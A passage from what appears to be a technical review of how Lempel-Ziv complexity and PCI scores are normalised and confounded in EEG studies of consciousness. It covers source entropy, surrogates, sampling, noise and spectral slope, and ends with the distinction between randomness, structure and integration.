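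How much this matters depends on the binarisation threshold. Ruffini recommends the median, which puts half the values on each side and so guarantees a source entropy of 1. A mean threshold splits skewed values unevenly, but the effect may be small. For example, if an EEG channel behaves like narrow-band Gaussian noise, about 46 per cent of its amplitude values lie above their mean, and the source entropy is still 0.994. A threshold that few values exceed lowers the entropy much more.

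### Dividing by source entropy

PCI, the perturbational complexity index, uses such a threshold. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, recorded the first 300 milliseconds of the brain's response to a TMS pulse and estimated which parts of the cortex it came from. Their binary matrix has a 1 wherever and whenever a cortical source responded significantly, and a 0 everywhere else. They then divided the Lempel-Ziv complexity by H, the source entropy of the matrix. *Strength-dependent perturbation of whole-brain model working in different regimes reveals the role of fluctuations in brain dynamics* writes out the full formula:

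PCI = m / (nH/log₂ n) = m log₂ n / (nH).

The denominator is the approximate word count of a random string with the same length and the same proportion of ones, so random strings score about 1. Adjusting for the proportion of ones raises the score of the string with 10 per cent ones from 0.47 to 1, because its source entropy is 0.469. The alternating string has a source entropy of 1, so its score stays at 0.03.

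This normalisation removes the effect of how many entries are significant, but not of how they are arranged, so a local response can still score low because its ones are concentrated in a few rows. Suppose a pulse activates only a tenth of the cortical sources, and each of these switches on and off at random while the rest stay silent. Five per cent of the entries are ones, and the source entropy is 0.286. The entropy rate is only 0.1 bits per symbol, because nine in every ten entries are always 0. The score is 0.1/0.286, or about 0.35. The same number of ones scattered at random over the whole matrix would score 1.

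Ruffini calls the same quotient ρ₁ and interprets it as the entropy rate divided by the entropy estimated from symbol frequencies alone. He proposes that consciousness may go with high apparent entropy and low algorithmic complexity, which would make the quotient low, whereas Casali and colleagues expect PCI to be high in conscious people. Both use the same formula, so deciding whether a high or low value indicates consciousness requires a theory or data.

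#### When source entropy is close to zero

Dividing by H is unreliable when almost every symbol is the same. For example, LZ76 splits a string of 1,024 symbols with a single 1 in its second half into three words: the first 0, a run of zeros ending in the 1, and a copy of earlier zeros. The source entropy is 0.0112, so the denominator nH/log₂ n is 1.14 and the score is 2.6, more than twice the score of fair coin tosses. If the 1 comes early in the string, there is usually a fourth word, and the score is 3.5. Adding a second 1 raises the denominator by more than 80 per cent, to 2.09. A string with no ones has a source entropy of zero, so its score is undefined.

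An experiment on cultured neurons shows how this can affect a result. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* compares responses to electrical stimulation before and after a dose of carbachol, a drug that imitates the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. PCI rose by 22 per cent on average (p = 0.023). But in one culture, a large rise in PCI came with a large fall in source entropy. The drug had reduced the number of significant responses there, and the remaining ones did not look more complex. When the researchers excluded this culture as an outlier, the average increase dropped to 11 per cent and was no longer significant (p = 0.067).

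In another culture in the same experiment, PCI rose from 0.22 to 0.35 after the drug while source entropy barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.93, so a shrinking denominator cannot explain the increase. The researchers chose the exclusion after seeing the data, and a p-value of 0.067 does not show that the drug had no effect. However, they also found no significant change when they calculated PCI from the filtered voltage instead of the spikes, which makes the original result less convincing.

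Researchers can protect against the problem by requiring a minimum response. Casali and colleagues warn that PCI is reliable only if the pulse produces a significant cortical response. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* applies a minimum by checking that every matrix has a source entropy above 0.08. A matrix has that entropy when 1 per cent of its entries are ones, the proportion that the study's significance test would produce by chance. Below this limit, all the ones could be false positives, which are likely to be scattered and hard to compress.

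Ruffini also suggests subtracting instead of dividing:

ρ₂ = H − ρ₀.

A high ρ₂ means that the order of the symbols makes the string more compressible than their frequencies suggest, so ρ₂ falls as the string becomes more random. It is 0.97 for the alternating string and about 0 for both random ones. When the LZ76 count is used for size, the string with a single 1 in its second half has a ρ₂ of −0.02, close to the value for random strings, while its quotient was 2.6. The program attached to Ruffini's note subtracts in the opposite order, so its results have the opposite sign from the formula in the text. For machine learning, Ruffini would rather keep the compressed size and the entropies as separate measures, which avoids choosing between a quotient and a difference.

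### Dividing by surrogates

Instead of calculating the word count of a comparable random string, researchers can create such strings and compress them. The simplest way is to shuffle the symbols:

score = m / (average m of the shuffled copies).

Shuffling a binary signal keeps the proportion of ones but destroys their order. Lempel-Ziv complexity is biased by the numbers of zeros and ones, so Tagliazucchi, working with activity from a simulated brain network, shuffled each signal 100 times and divided its complexity by the average for the shuffled versions. For long strings, this gives about the same result as dividing by the source entropy. It works better for short strings because the shuffled copies have the same length as the original and go through the same program, so much of the error from finite length cancels in the division.

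Shuffling also fails when a recording is nearly silent, although the scores are less obviously wrong. A constant string is identical to all its shuffled copies, so it scores exactly 1, the same as random noise. The string with a single 1 in its second half has 3 words, and its shuffled copies average about 3.5, so it scores 0.86. A researcher who saw only these scores might mistake an inactive channel for a very complex one.

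When a recording has several channels, the score also depends on what the researcher shuffles. Suppose four electrodes record the same random sequence of zeros and ones, so that each column, the four symbols recorded at one moment, contains four identical symbols. Shuffling all the symbols together breaks up these columns, and the original scores about 0.25 because three-quarters of its symbols are copies. Shuffling the order of the columns while leaving each one intact keeps the copies in the surrogates too, so the score is about 1. Shuffling single symbols therefore tests for any kind of order, while shuffling columns tests only for order in time.

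Phase-randomised surrogates keep more of the original signal. A Fourier transform breaks the signal down into sine waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude and a phase, which is its position in the cycle at the start. The researcher keeps the amplitudes, draws new phases at random and adds the waves together again. The surrogate has the same power spectrum as the original, so its fast and slow rhythms are equally strong, and it has the same autocorrelation, which measures how similar the signal is to itself after a delay. The researcher then binarises and compresses the original and the surrogates in the same way:

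score = m / (average m of the phase-randomised copies).

This removes whatever part of the compressed size follows from the power spectrum. For example, if deep sleep lowers LZc only because slow waves become stronger, the surrogates should also become more compressible, and the score should stay about the same. But the method also hides some regularity. The alternating string has a single frequency, so its surrogates are also alternating strings and it scores 1, even though it is almost perfectly compressible. The score shows only whether a signal has structure beyond what follows from its spectrum.

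Phase randomisation also changes the distribution of values. Adding many waves with random phases tends to produce a bell curve, even if the original signal had rare, large spikes. If a researcher treats the random string with 10 per cent ones as a signal, its surrogates have roughly half their values above the mean. They become strings of about 102 words, so the original again scores about 0.47. Researchers can correct this by replacing each surrogate value with the original value of the same rank, which restores the proportion of ones but slightly alters the spectrum.

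For recordings with several channels, adding the same random phase to every channel at a given frequency preserves the correlations between channels. Drawing separate phases for each channel destroys them, so the baseline contains no coordination between brain areas. A study should therefore report which method it used.

### Calibrating with a constant and a random file

Formulas based on word counts don't apply directly to the output of zlib or LZMA, because file sizes also include headers, code tables and the effects of byte encoding. Avinery and colleagues correct for these by compressing two more files of the same length and format as the data. One repeats a single symbol, and the other contains random symbols from the same alphabet. Their score is

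(C − C_const) / (C_rand − C_const),

where C is the compressed size of the data. Suppose that a researcher stores a binary recording of 62,500 symbols with one byte per symbol, and that it compresses to 5,100 bytes. The compressed fraction is 0.08, which looks very redundant, but most of the saving comes from using a whole byte for each binary symbol. If the constant file compresses to 100 bytes and the random one to 10,100, the calibrated score is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5.

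Avinery and colleagues tested the method on the Ising model, a grid of small magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Its exact entropy is known, so they could check their estimates. With 1,000 snapshots of a 64-by-64 grid, the estimates were within 5 per cent of the true entropy at most temperatures, even though the snapshots covered only a tiny proportion of the grid's 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states.

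The researchers also used the compressor to decide how finely to divide continuous values. Too few bins discard real differences, and too many fill the file with meaningless digits that cannot be compressed. In both cases the calibrated score rises towards that of a random file. They chose the number of bins that gave the lowest score, because compression gives an upper bound on entropy. This was about 170 bins per angle for a simulated chain molecule and 11 for a folding protein. The same approach could help choose bins for EEG or network activity, but the best number for one dataset may not suit another.

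Calibration does not correct for the proportion of ones, because the random file has equal numbers of each symbol. The random string with 10 per cent ones still scores less than half. The method also fails for very short strings. With 16 binary symbols packed into two bytes, zlib compresses the constant and random files to the same size, so the score is 0/0.

Flattening a matrix can cause a larger error. Brigatti and de Sousa Filho (2022), in *Comment on "Universal and accessible entropy estimation using a compression algorithm"*, applied the calibrated method to 68 maps of cities, each a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with values of 0 or 1. The method gave higher entropy estimates than those based on the frequencies of two-dimensional blocks of cells, with a median error of 91 per cent. Flattening a grid into a string puts some neighbouring cells far apart, so the compressor can't use the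 resemblance between them. This happened even though the researchers read the cells along a Hilbert curve, a winding path designed to keep neighbours close together. They argue that the Ising model was a poor test because flattening happens not to affect the statistics that determine its entropy estimate.

An activity matrix is also a two-dimensional pattern, so its calibrated score may be too high for the same reason. The error could be much smaller than in the city maps, which have unusually long-range correlations. Nobody knows the true entropy of a city map, so the comparison relies on a second estimate, but Brigatti and de Sousa Filho report that other block methods gave equivalent results.

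### Scores above 1

Short strings can easily score above 1. The string 0001101001000101 has six LZ76 words and scores 6/4 = 1.5, while sixteen zeros have two words and score 0.5. Many papers nevertheless describe n/log₂ n as the maximum number of words and give the range of the score as 0 to 1. Montoya and colleagues do so, although they call n/log₂ n a "practical upper bound". *Individual stability of single-channel EEG measures over one year in healthy adults* gives the same range for segments of 4,096 samples, for which n/log₂ n is 341.

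Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues (2013), in *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size*, explain why the limit fails. The bound that Lempel and Ziv proved is

m < n / [(1 − ε) log₂ n], where ε = 2(1 + log₂ log₂ 2n) / log₂ n.

The correction ε approaches zero as the string grows, but it falls to 0.1 only at about 4 × 10⁵⁰ symbols. At 1,024 symbols ε is 0.89, so the proven limit is about 947 words rather than the 102 it would be without the correction, and the score could in principle reach 9.2. At 4,096 symbols the limit on the score is still 4.6. These limits are loose and typical scores are lower, but the theorem does not justify a maximum of 1 for any real recording.

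Random strings do not reach the maximum number of LZ76 words either. Estevez-Rams and colleagues built strings with as many words as possible by going through all binary patterns in order of length and adding each one that LZ76 would count as a new word. Their 39-symbol example has 12 words and scores 1.63. A short program can generate such strings, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. Yet they have more LZ76 words than typical random strings at nearly every length tested, up to a million symbols. Dividing by the value for a shuffled or random string therefore doesn't guarantee a score below 1 either.

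The researchers suggest dividing by the word count of one of these constructed strings instead, which keeps the score between 0 and 1 at any length and makes it easier to interpret. They tested how well this estimates the entropy rate, using sequences of 100,000 symbols with known rates. For the logistic map, a simple equation that can produce chaotic behaviour, it was more accurate than dividing by n/log₂ n at all three settings they tried, and its largest error was 4.9 per cent. For biased coins, dividing by n/log₂ n was generally more accurate.

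### Comparing scores between recordings

The normalisations disagree about the three strings of 1,024 symbols, even in the asymptotic approximation:

| Normalisation | Alternating | Fair coin | Random, 10% ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per symbol, m/n | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| n/log₂ n | 0.03 | 1 | 0.47 |
| nH/log₂ n, as in PCI | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Time-shuffled surrogates | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Phase-randomised surrogates | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
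| Constant and random calibration | 0.01 | 1 | 0.46 |

The calibration row uses LZ76 word counts instead of file sizes. The alternating string scores far below the sparse random one when the counts are normalised by n/log₂ n, but above it when they are normalised by phase-randomised surrogates. Multiplying by a constant therefore can't put scores from studies that normalise differently on one scale, because the correction differs from string to string.

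Studies use the name PCI for different calculations. Researchers often take a PCI of 0.31 as the boundary between unconscious and conscious states. But in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) used a computer model of the brain and divided the complexity of its activity after a simulated pulse by the complexity of the same simulation without one. A value of 1 means that the pulse did not change the complexity, and the highest values were about 5, so the 0.31 boundary does not apply to this version.

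Even with the same normalisation, scores depend on the length of the string. With n/log₂ n, halving the length of an alternating string from 1,024 symbols to 512 nearly doubles its score, from 0.029 to 0.053. The size of this error also depends on how regular the signal is, so no single correction works for every recording. Ruffini advises keeping the string length constant across datasets and as long as possible.

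Adding channels can also lower the score, because neighbouring EEG electrodes record overlapping signals. Ten channels of independent random activity score about 1. If a second electrode next to each one picks up exactly the same signal, the matrix has twice as many symbols but no new information, and the score falls to about 0.5. A dense cap can therefore give a lower score than a sparse one on the same head. Using shorter segments from the dense cap would equalise the string lengths but leave the overlap. To compare the two recordings, researchers should select matching electrodes from the dense cap and use segments of the same duration.

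Scores are comparable only if the binarisation threshold matches as well. Breyton and colleagues binarised their human EEG recordings at 3 standard deviations. In a Gaussian signal, only about one value in 740 lies that far above the mean, so the binary string can carry at most 0.015 bits per symbol. With a median threshold, it could carry up to 1 bit per symbol. Without division by source entropy, the two thresholds could give scores for the same recording that differ by a factor of more than 60.

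## What changes the score in recorded signals

Each choice researchers make before compressing a recording can raise or lower the score without any change in the brain. Noise and muscle activity can do the same. Even when a change in score comes from the brain, it may reflect a simpler property of the signal, such as the balance between slow and fast activity.

### Threshold

A binarised signal keeps only the moments when the original crossed its threshold. The voltage of a steady 10 Hz rhythm (ten cycles per second) crosses its mean twice per cycle, so its symbols switch 20 times per second. Some studies, like Schartner and colleagues', instead binarise the signal's amplitude, calculated with the Hilbert transform. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* also uses the mean amplitude as the threshold. *Complexity and 1/f slope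 jointly reflect brain states* (Medel, Irani and colleagues, 2023) uses the raw signal and its median.

Switching from voltage to amplitude can raise or lower the score. If a rhythm slowly grows and shrinks, its amplitude crosses the mean amplitude much less often than its voltage crosses the mean voltage, so the amplitude gives a lower score. If the rhythm is almost perfectly steady, its amplitude stays so close to the mean that tiny amounts of noise determine which symbol each sample gets, and the amplitude gives a higher score.

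The choice between a mean and a median threshold matters less, unless large spikes shift the mean. Drift lowers the score with either threshold. If the voltage climbs during a segment by more than it fluctuates, the first half becomes mostly zeros and the second half mostly ones. Many researchers therefore subtract slow trends before binarising.

Aboy, Hornero and colleagues (2006), in *Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure*, made an early attempt to identify which signal properties the score reflects. They concluded that the score is particularly useful for estimating the bandwidth of random signals, or the width of their frequency range. Balasubramanian, Prabhu and Nagaraj (2013), in *Comment on ‘Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure’*, accepted the general approach but disputed three of the paper's claims: that the score rises with the frequency of a sine wave,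 that it is insensitive to the number of harmonics in a periodic signal, and that amplitude modulation does not increase it.

Counting words by hand suggests that the effects of frequency, harmonics and amplitude modulation on the score depend on sampling and binarisation. If each cycle of a sine wave takes a whole number of samples, and at least four, the LZ76 algorithm splits the binarised wave into four words at any frequency. The last word copies everything after the first cycle. At 200 samples per second, 5 Hz and 10 Hz waves therefore get the same count. A 13 Hz wave takes about 15.4 samples per cycle, so its runs of zeros and ones vary in length and produce extra words. A harmonic changes the binarised string only if it moves or adds threshold crossings. Amplitude modulation doesn't change the string if the threshold is at zero, because the wave still crosses zero at the same moments.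 If the researcher binarises the Hilbert amplitude instead, the string depends only on the amplitude modulation.

### Sampling rate, filters and segment length

A higher sampling rate lowers the score. Suppose that a signal crosses its threshold at random moments, 20 times per second on average. The faster the sampling, the more often a symbol simply repeats the one before:

| Samples per second | Samples that differ from the previous one | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) |
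|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 0.65 |
| 250 | 7% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.14 |

The signal is the same in all three rows. Recordings from different machines therefore need the same sampling rate before anyone compares their scores.

Low-pass filters also lower the score, because removing fast activity makes neighbouring samples more alike. For a Gaussian signal binarised at its mean, the chance that a symbol differs from the previous one is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between neighbouring samples. For pure noise filtered to 1–45 Hz and sampled 250 times per second, r is about 0.80 and symbols switch about 21 per cent of the time. The entropy rate is then at most 0.74 bits per symbol, so even pure noise would score well below 1 on a long recording.

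Medel and colleagues found that complexity changed in the same direction in simulated signals. Removing all activity above a cut-off frequency lowered the complexity, especially in signals with a lot of fast activity. Levelling off the power at low frequencies raised it, especially in signals with strong slow activity. A high-pass filter, which removes slow activity, should therefore raise the score too.

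Filters can also change how well a score separates states. *Spectral Slope and Lempel–Ziv Complexity as Robust Markers of Brain States* reports that complexity distinguished sleep stages, quiet wakefulness and active tasks better at 1–45 Hz than at 30–45 Hz.

Short segments tend to raise the score, especially for regular signals, so they can shrink the difference between regular and irregular states. The brain's state may change partway through a very long segment. In Medel and colleagues' simulations, windows between 2 and 20 seconds gave essentially the same relation between complexity and the power spectrum.

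### Number and order of channels

Averaging the scores of individual channels ignores any resemblance between channels. If the researcher instead combines the channels into one string, electrodes that pick up overlapping signals lower the score. Interpolation, which replaces a faulty channel with an average of its neighbours, also lowers it because the new channel adds symbols but almost no information.

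The order of flattening also matters. Suppose a recording has 25 independent channels of 2,500 time steps each, and every channel has a 1 in 40 chance of switching at each time step, which gives an entropy rate of 0.17 bits per symbol. If the string contains one whole channel after another, the score should be a little above 0.17. If it contains one time step after another, the best match usually starts at the previous time step, 25 symbols back, and lasts until some channel switches, after about 40 symbols on average. A few earlier time steps offer longer matches, but by a rough calculation the score is still between 0.3 and 0.4. The scores for the two orders converge only for much longer strings.

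Channel order also gives a lower score than time order when one electrode repeats another's signal a few milliseconds later. The repeated stretch stays in one piece, so LZ76 can copy it, whereas time order breaks it up with symbols from the other electrodes.

### Noise and muscle activity

Measurement noise usually raises the score. If neighbouring samples of a smooth brain signal have a correlation of 0.99, and the amplifier adds unrelated noise with a tenth of the signal's variance, the correlation falls to 0.9. The share of samples at which the symbol switches then roughly triples, from 4.5 to 14 per cent.

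Amplifier noise raises the score more when the brain signal is weaker, because the noise stays the same. A severely damaged brain that produces very little electrical activity could therefore score higher than a healthier one. Binarisation makes this problem hard to see because it removes information about how large the original voltages were.

Scalp electrodes record electrical activity from muscles in the face, jaw and neck as well as from the brain. Much of this muscle activity is above 20 Hz, and its fast, irregular fluctuations tend to raise the score. Muscles relax in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, so the score can fall even if the brain's activity has not become less complex. A low-pass filter removes some of the muscle activity but cannot separate it from brain activity at the frequencies it keeps. Blinks add large, slow deflections that usually lower the score. Electrodes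 placed directly on the brain pick up much less activity from muscles and blinks.

### Autocorrelation

Sampling, filtering and noise all act on the score partly by changing how closely each sample resembles the one before. Montoya and colleagues asked how much of Lempel-Ziv complexity this resemblance explains. They measured it with the lag-1 autocorrelation r, which is 1 if neighbouring samples always match and 0 if they are unrelated. For a two-state chain that is equally likely to switch from either state, the chance of switching is (1 − r)/2, so the entropy rate is

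h = H₂((1 − r)/2), where H₂(q) = q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)).

The entropy rate of such a chain is 0.72 bits per symbol at an autocorrelation of r = 0.6 and 0.29 at r = 0.9. Autocorrelation completely determines this rate, so the Lempel-Ziv score can add only estimation error. In simulations of 64 chains at each setting from r = 0.6 to 0.95, complexity fell steadily as r increased.

The second test used random Cantor sets, which have correlations over longer distances. A program makes each set by splitting an interval in half, keeping each half with a fixed probability, and repeating this on every surviving piece. Complexity again fell as autocorrelation rose, but the relationship was more curved. A third test replaced longer and longer windows of such a sequence with their rounded averages, and complexity and autocorrelation changed together.

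The EEG recordings came from two earlier experiments. In the first, 51 people looked at emotional faces while 46 electrodes recorded the response. Trials with higher autocorrelation had lower complexity, both in the first 100 milliseconds, before the face appeared, and in the last 200 milliseconds of the recording. In the second, people rested with their eyes open or closed. With eyes closed, autocorrelation was higher and complexity lower at the 53 electrodes, and the two conditions formed clearly separate clusters. Autocorrelation and complexity also varied together over time in 75-second windows.

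Montoya and colleagues conclude that, in typical EEG recordings, Lempel-Ziv complexity may not capture more than standard correlation methods do. Autocorrelation is easier to compute, needs no threshold, and relates more directly to known mechanisms such as synchronised rhythms. They recommend that researchers check autocorrelation before attributing any further meaning to a change in complexity.

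The EEG evidence covers a narrower case than this conclusion. The researchers filtered the signals to the alpha band, 8 to 13 Hz, before analysing the responses to faces. Samples were half a millisecond apart, so a pure wave in this band has a lag-1 autocorrelation between 0.9992 and 0.9997, depending on its frequency. Both measures then mostly reflect how fast the wave oscillates, so close agreement between them is hard to avoid. A 100-millisecond window also contains only about one alpha cycle. The resting analysis used data from one person, although the abstract describes the relation as holding across subjects.

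The researchers also state that the two measures are not mathematically equivalent, because one coefficient cannot represent every kind of order. For example, suppose a string consists of groups of three symbols. The first two are coin tosses, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two symbols are uncorrelated, so the autocorrelation is zero at every delay. But every third symbol is predictable from the two before it, so the entropy rate is 0.67 bits per symbol, and a Lempel-Ziv score would approach that value on a long enough string. The study's tests could not determine whether EEG contains much order of this kind.

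Other summaries of the autocorrelation may track complexity less well. Medel and colleagues measured how long the autocorrelation of simulated signals took to fall by half. Longer times went with lower complexity when the slowest frequencies followed the same power law as the rest, but this relation was much weaker when the power levelled off below a few hertz, as it may in real recordings.

### Estimating the entropy rate without symbols

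Complexity via State-space Entropy Rate (CSER), an alternative to Lempel-Ziv, keeps the original voltages and uses a model to estimate their entropy rate. Its developers object that Lempel-Ziv complexity loses information through binarisation, needs several seconds of data, and has no principled way to divide a score among frequencies.

A state-space model treats the recording as a noisy view of a hidden state. At each step the hidden state changes according to a linear rule, and the recorded value is a weighted combination of the state's components plus noise. The procedure has three steps. The researcher first scales the signal to a variance of 1, then fits the model, and finally uses it to predict each sample from all the earlier ones. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the entropy rate is

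h = ½ log₂(2πe σ²).

Past values of white noise don't help predict the next one, so σ² is 1 and h is 2.05 bits. If each sample equals 0.9 times the previous one plus independent noise, σ² is 0.19 and h falls to 0.85 bits. With a factor of 0.99, h is −0.78 bits. Entropy can be negative for continuous values, but higher entropy still means a less predictable signal.

In tests on simulated data, CSER came close to the true entropy rate within about 1,000 samples. Lempel-Ziv needed far more when the signal depended on many earlier values. CSER can also track how unpredictable the signal is from one sample to the next. In one monkey that heard a series of tones, an unexpected tone raised the entropy rate about 20 milliseconds before the usual peak in the brain's response. That result depends on keeping CSER's model fixed throughout each trial. When the researchers refitted the model in short windows,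 the entropy rates for expected and unexpected tones did not differ significantly.

CSER changed in the same direction as Lempel-Ziv complexity in all three comparisons of brain states: 15 people on LSD or a placebo, nine people awake or in dreamless sleep, and four monkeys awake or anaesthetised. The advantage is that CSER can be divided by frequency. Let S(f) be the power at frequency f, scaled so that its average is 1. Then

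h = ½ log₂(2πe) + ½ × (average of log₂ S(f) over all frequencies).

This average is the sum of the contributions from each frequency band. In all three comparisons, the gamma band, which the researchers defined as everything above 25 Hz, contributed most to the difference. They interpret this as support for old proposals that link fast activity to consciousness.

The width of the gamma band accounts for some of this result. The recordings had 200 samples per second, so h averages over frequencies up to 100 Hz, and the gamma band takes up three-quarters of that range. The scaling matters too. Suppose that in sleep, waves below 4 Hz strengthen enough to double the signal's variance, while all faster activity stays the same. Rescaling then halves the power at every frequency above 4 Hz, which lowers h by 0.375 bits in the gamma band and by another 0.105 bits in the bands between 4 and 25 Hz.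 Most of the change would appear in the gamma band, although gamma activity had not changed.

The LSD result is harder to explain this way, because gamma's contribution rose while every other band's fell slightly. Fast activity must therefore have increased relative to the rest. In MEG recordings, extra muscle tension could contribute to that increase. Muscle tension is a less likely explanation for the results from the monkeys, whose electrodes lay on the surface of the brain.

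The researchers calculated CSER for each channel separately, and the formula shows that a single channel's value depends only on its power spectrum. CSER still distinguished the states about as well as Lempel-Ziv complexity did, which suggests that the spectrum may be enough to produce the known differences in score.

### The slope of the power spectrum

Slow brain activity is generally stronger than fast activity. Outside the peaks that rhythms produce, power falls with frequency f roughly as 1/fˢ. The exponent s, often called the spectral slope, measures how steeply it falls. For white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, s is 0. When s is 2, doubling the frequency divides the power by four.

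Medel and colleagues generated 256 signals with spectral slopes between 0 and 2. They fixed the power at every frequency and chose the phases at random, so the signals differed only in their spectra and by chance. Complexity fell steadily as the slope steepened, and a simple curve fitted the relation with an R² above 0.99. Making the phases more alike had little effect on complexity until nearly all the waves started at the same point in their cycles.

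The slope may reflect the balance between excitation and inhibition, the signals that make neurons more or less likely to fire. In a simulated network of spiking neurons, tested at 21 levels of inhibition, stronger inhibition gave a steeper slope and lower complexity. The same two changes appeared in two monkeys and two rats under propofol, an anaesthetic that strengthens inhibition.

Slope and complexity were much less closely related in the animals than in the simulations. Electrodes where propofol steepened the slope more also tended to show a larger fall in complexity, but the change in slope explained only about 20 per cent of the variation (r² = 0.20), and one rat showed no significant relation. Medel and colleagues describe a one-to-one mapping in both simulated and recorded data, but their figures support this only for the simulations. The choice of frequencies may partly explain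 the weaker relation in animals, since they measured the slope between 30 and 80 Hz, while complexity also depends on slower activity. *Spectral Slope and Lempel–Ziv Complexity as Robust Markers of Brain States* found that the two measures carried very similar information over the broader range of 1–45 Hz.

### Patients and phase-randomised surrogates

Maschke, Belloli and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether the power spectrum accounts for the diagnostic value of Lempel-Ziv complexity in unresponsive patients. In *The role of etiology in the identification of clinical markers of consciousness*, a preprint with published code, they analysed EEG from 260 patients. Trained examiners had assessed the patients with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which scores behaviour such as following commands. The researchers binarised each channel at its mean in ten-second segments. They then normalised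 the complexity in two separate ways, dividing it by the average for 100 shuffled copies or by the average for 100 phase-randomised copies, which keep the original power spectrum.

The shuffle-normalised score correlated with the spectral exponent at 0.93, with flatter spectra giving higher complexity. Phase normalisation reduced the correlation to 0.52, so the corrected score still partly depended on the spectrum.

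The diagnostic results differed by type of injury. In 84 patients with head injuries or strokes, the shuffle-normalised score correlated with the diagnosed level of consciousness (0.34) and the behavioural score (0.39), and it separated responsive from unresponsive patients. All of these effects weakened after phase normalisation, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Controlling for the spectral exponent also eliminated the shuffle-normalised score's two correlations.

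Maschke and colleagues conclude that spectral changes explain the diagnostic value of complexity "largely, but not exclusively". They qualify the claim for two reasons. The shuffle-normalised score generally had stronger diagnostic effects than the spectral exponent, so the exponent may miss useful information, perhaps about rhythms that stand out from the overall slope. In patients whose brains had been deprived of oxygen, phase normalisation also revealed some diagnostic value that the ordinary score had not shown.

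A weak correlation may remain even though the result lost significance. With 84 patients and a correction for seven measures, a correlation of around 0.2 could easily fail the test. The diagnoses also came from behaviour, so some patients classed as unresponsive may have been conscious, which would blur the differences between diagnoses for both versions of the score.

A flat spectrum isn't always a good sign. The patients with oxygen deprivation had weaker EEG overall, and those who did not recover tended to have flatter spectra than those who did, although the difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.06). Maschke and colleagues suggest that extreme flattening reflects widespread neuron death. Amplifier noise could also flatten the spectrum, since it makes up more of the recording when the brain's own signal is weak. Either way, a high complexity score in such a patient could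 accompany severe damage.

### Useful markers and what they measure

A score that the spectrum explains can still be useful, since a doctor can use it to tell patients apart without knowing why it works. *Spectral Slope and Lempel–Ziv Complexity as Robust Markers of Brain States* recommends both measures for distinguishing sleep, rest and active tasks, even though they largely overlap. *Altered periodic and aperiodic activities in patients with disorders of consciousness* also supports using the slope. It reports flatter spectra in minimally conscious patients than in patients who were awake but unresponsive, and adding measures of the overall spectrum to measures of rhythms improved the diagnosis.

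This defence justifies the score by its correlation with diagnoses rather than by the usual idea that conscious brains pass through a richer set of states. A researcher could often get a similar answer from the spectral slope, which few people would call a measure of the richness of experience. Stronger slow waves, more inhibition, less muscle activity or a different filter can all produce the same fall in complexity.

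The score can still be a valid estimate of unpredictability even though it depends on the spectrum. For a Gaussian signal, the formula behind CSER derives the entropy rate from the spectrum, so a steeper spectrum with the same variance means a more predictable signal. Medel and colleagues accordingly treat slope and complexity as two views of the same entropy. But a phase-randomised copy of the recording, which a computer builds from waves with random phases, has the same spectrum and would get nearly the same score. To attribute a fall in complexity to the brain's organisation beyond its spectrum, researchers need a difference that remains after comparison with such copies. No significant difference remained in Maschke and colleagues' patients with head injuries and strokes.

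## Randomness, structure and integration

Even a change in score that comes from the brain and remains after comparison with surrogates may not be a change in what people usually mean by complexity. The word covers at least three properties:

- Unpredictability is how much new information each symbol adds, given everything before it.
- Structure is how much there is to describe about a system's regularities, leaving aside details that are due to chance.
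- Integration is how strongly the parts of a system constrain one another.

A fair coin is as unpredictable as a binary source can be, but its output has almost no structure, because "toss a fair coin repeatedly" describes everything regular about it. Compression estimates unpredictability, so it gives coin tosses the highest score. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) point out that random objects have the highest entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, whereas a measure of how interesting an object is should be low for both simple and random objects.

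### Hard cases for a compressor

White noise binarised at its median has the same statistics as coin tosses, so its Lempel-Ziv score is about 1. Eight channels of independent coin tosses also score about 1, while eight channels that all carry the same sequence of tosses score about 0.13 on a long recording.

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long string that looks random. If the program and seed together take a few hundred bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of 62,500 symbols of output is also a few hundred bits, but a compressor still needs about 62,500 bits to store them. Designers want the output to be this hard to compress. *A Survey on Complexity Measures of Pseudo-Random Sequences* (2024) covers Lempel-Ziv complexity because compressibility matters in cryptography.

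Chaotic systems can produce similar output. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at each time step according to the same local rule. In Stephen Wolfram's rule 30,

new value = left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour),

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Suppose that a researcher records 25 neighbouring cells from an irregular part of the pattern for 2,500 steps. Each row determines nearly all of the next one, since only the two end cells depend on neighbours outside the recording. But a Lempel-Ziv compressor can use this only when almost a whole row recurs, and 25 cells have more than 33 million possible rows. The score is therefore close to 1.

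Encryption can hide even very simple patterns from a compression algorithm. A stream cipher expands a short secret key into a pseudorandom string and combines it with the recording by XOR. Encrypting a long alternating string with a 128-bit key raises its score from almost 0 to about 1, although anyone with the key can recover the original exactly. The string's Kolmogorov complexity rises by at most the combined length of the key and the cipher program.

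| Recording | Lempel-Ziv score | Unpredictability | Structure | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, one channel | About 1 | Maximal | Almost none | Undefined for one channel |
| Eight independent coin-tossing channels | About 1 | Maximal | Almost none | None |
| Eight channels repeating one coin toss | About 0.13 | One bit per column | Very little: one copying rule | Complete dependence, no specialisation |
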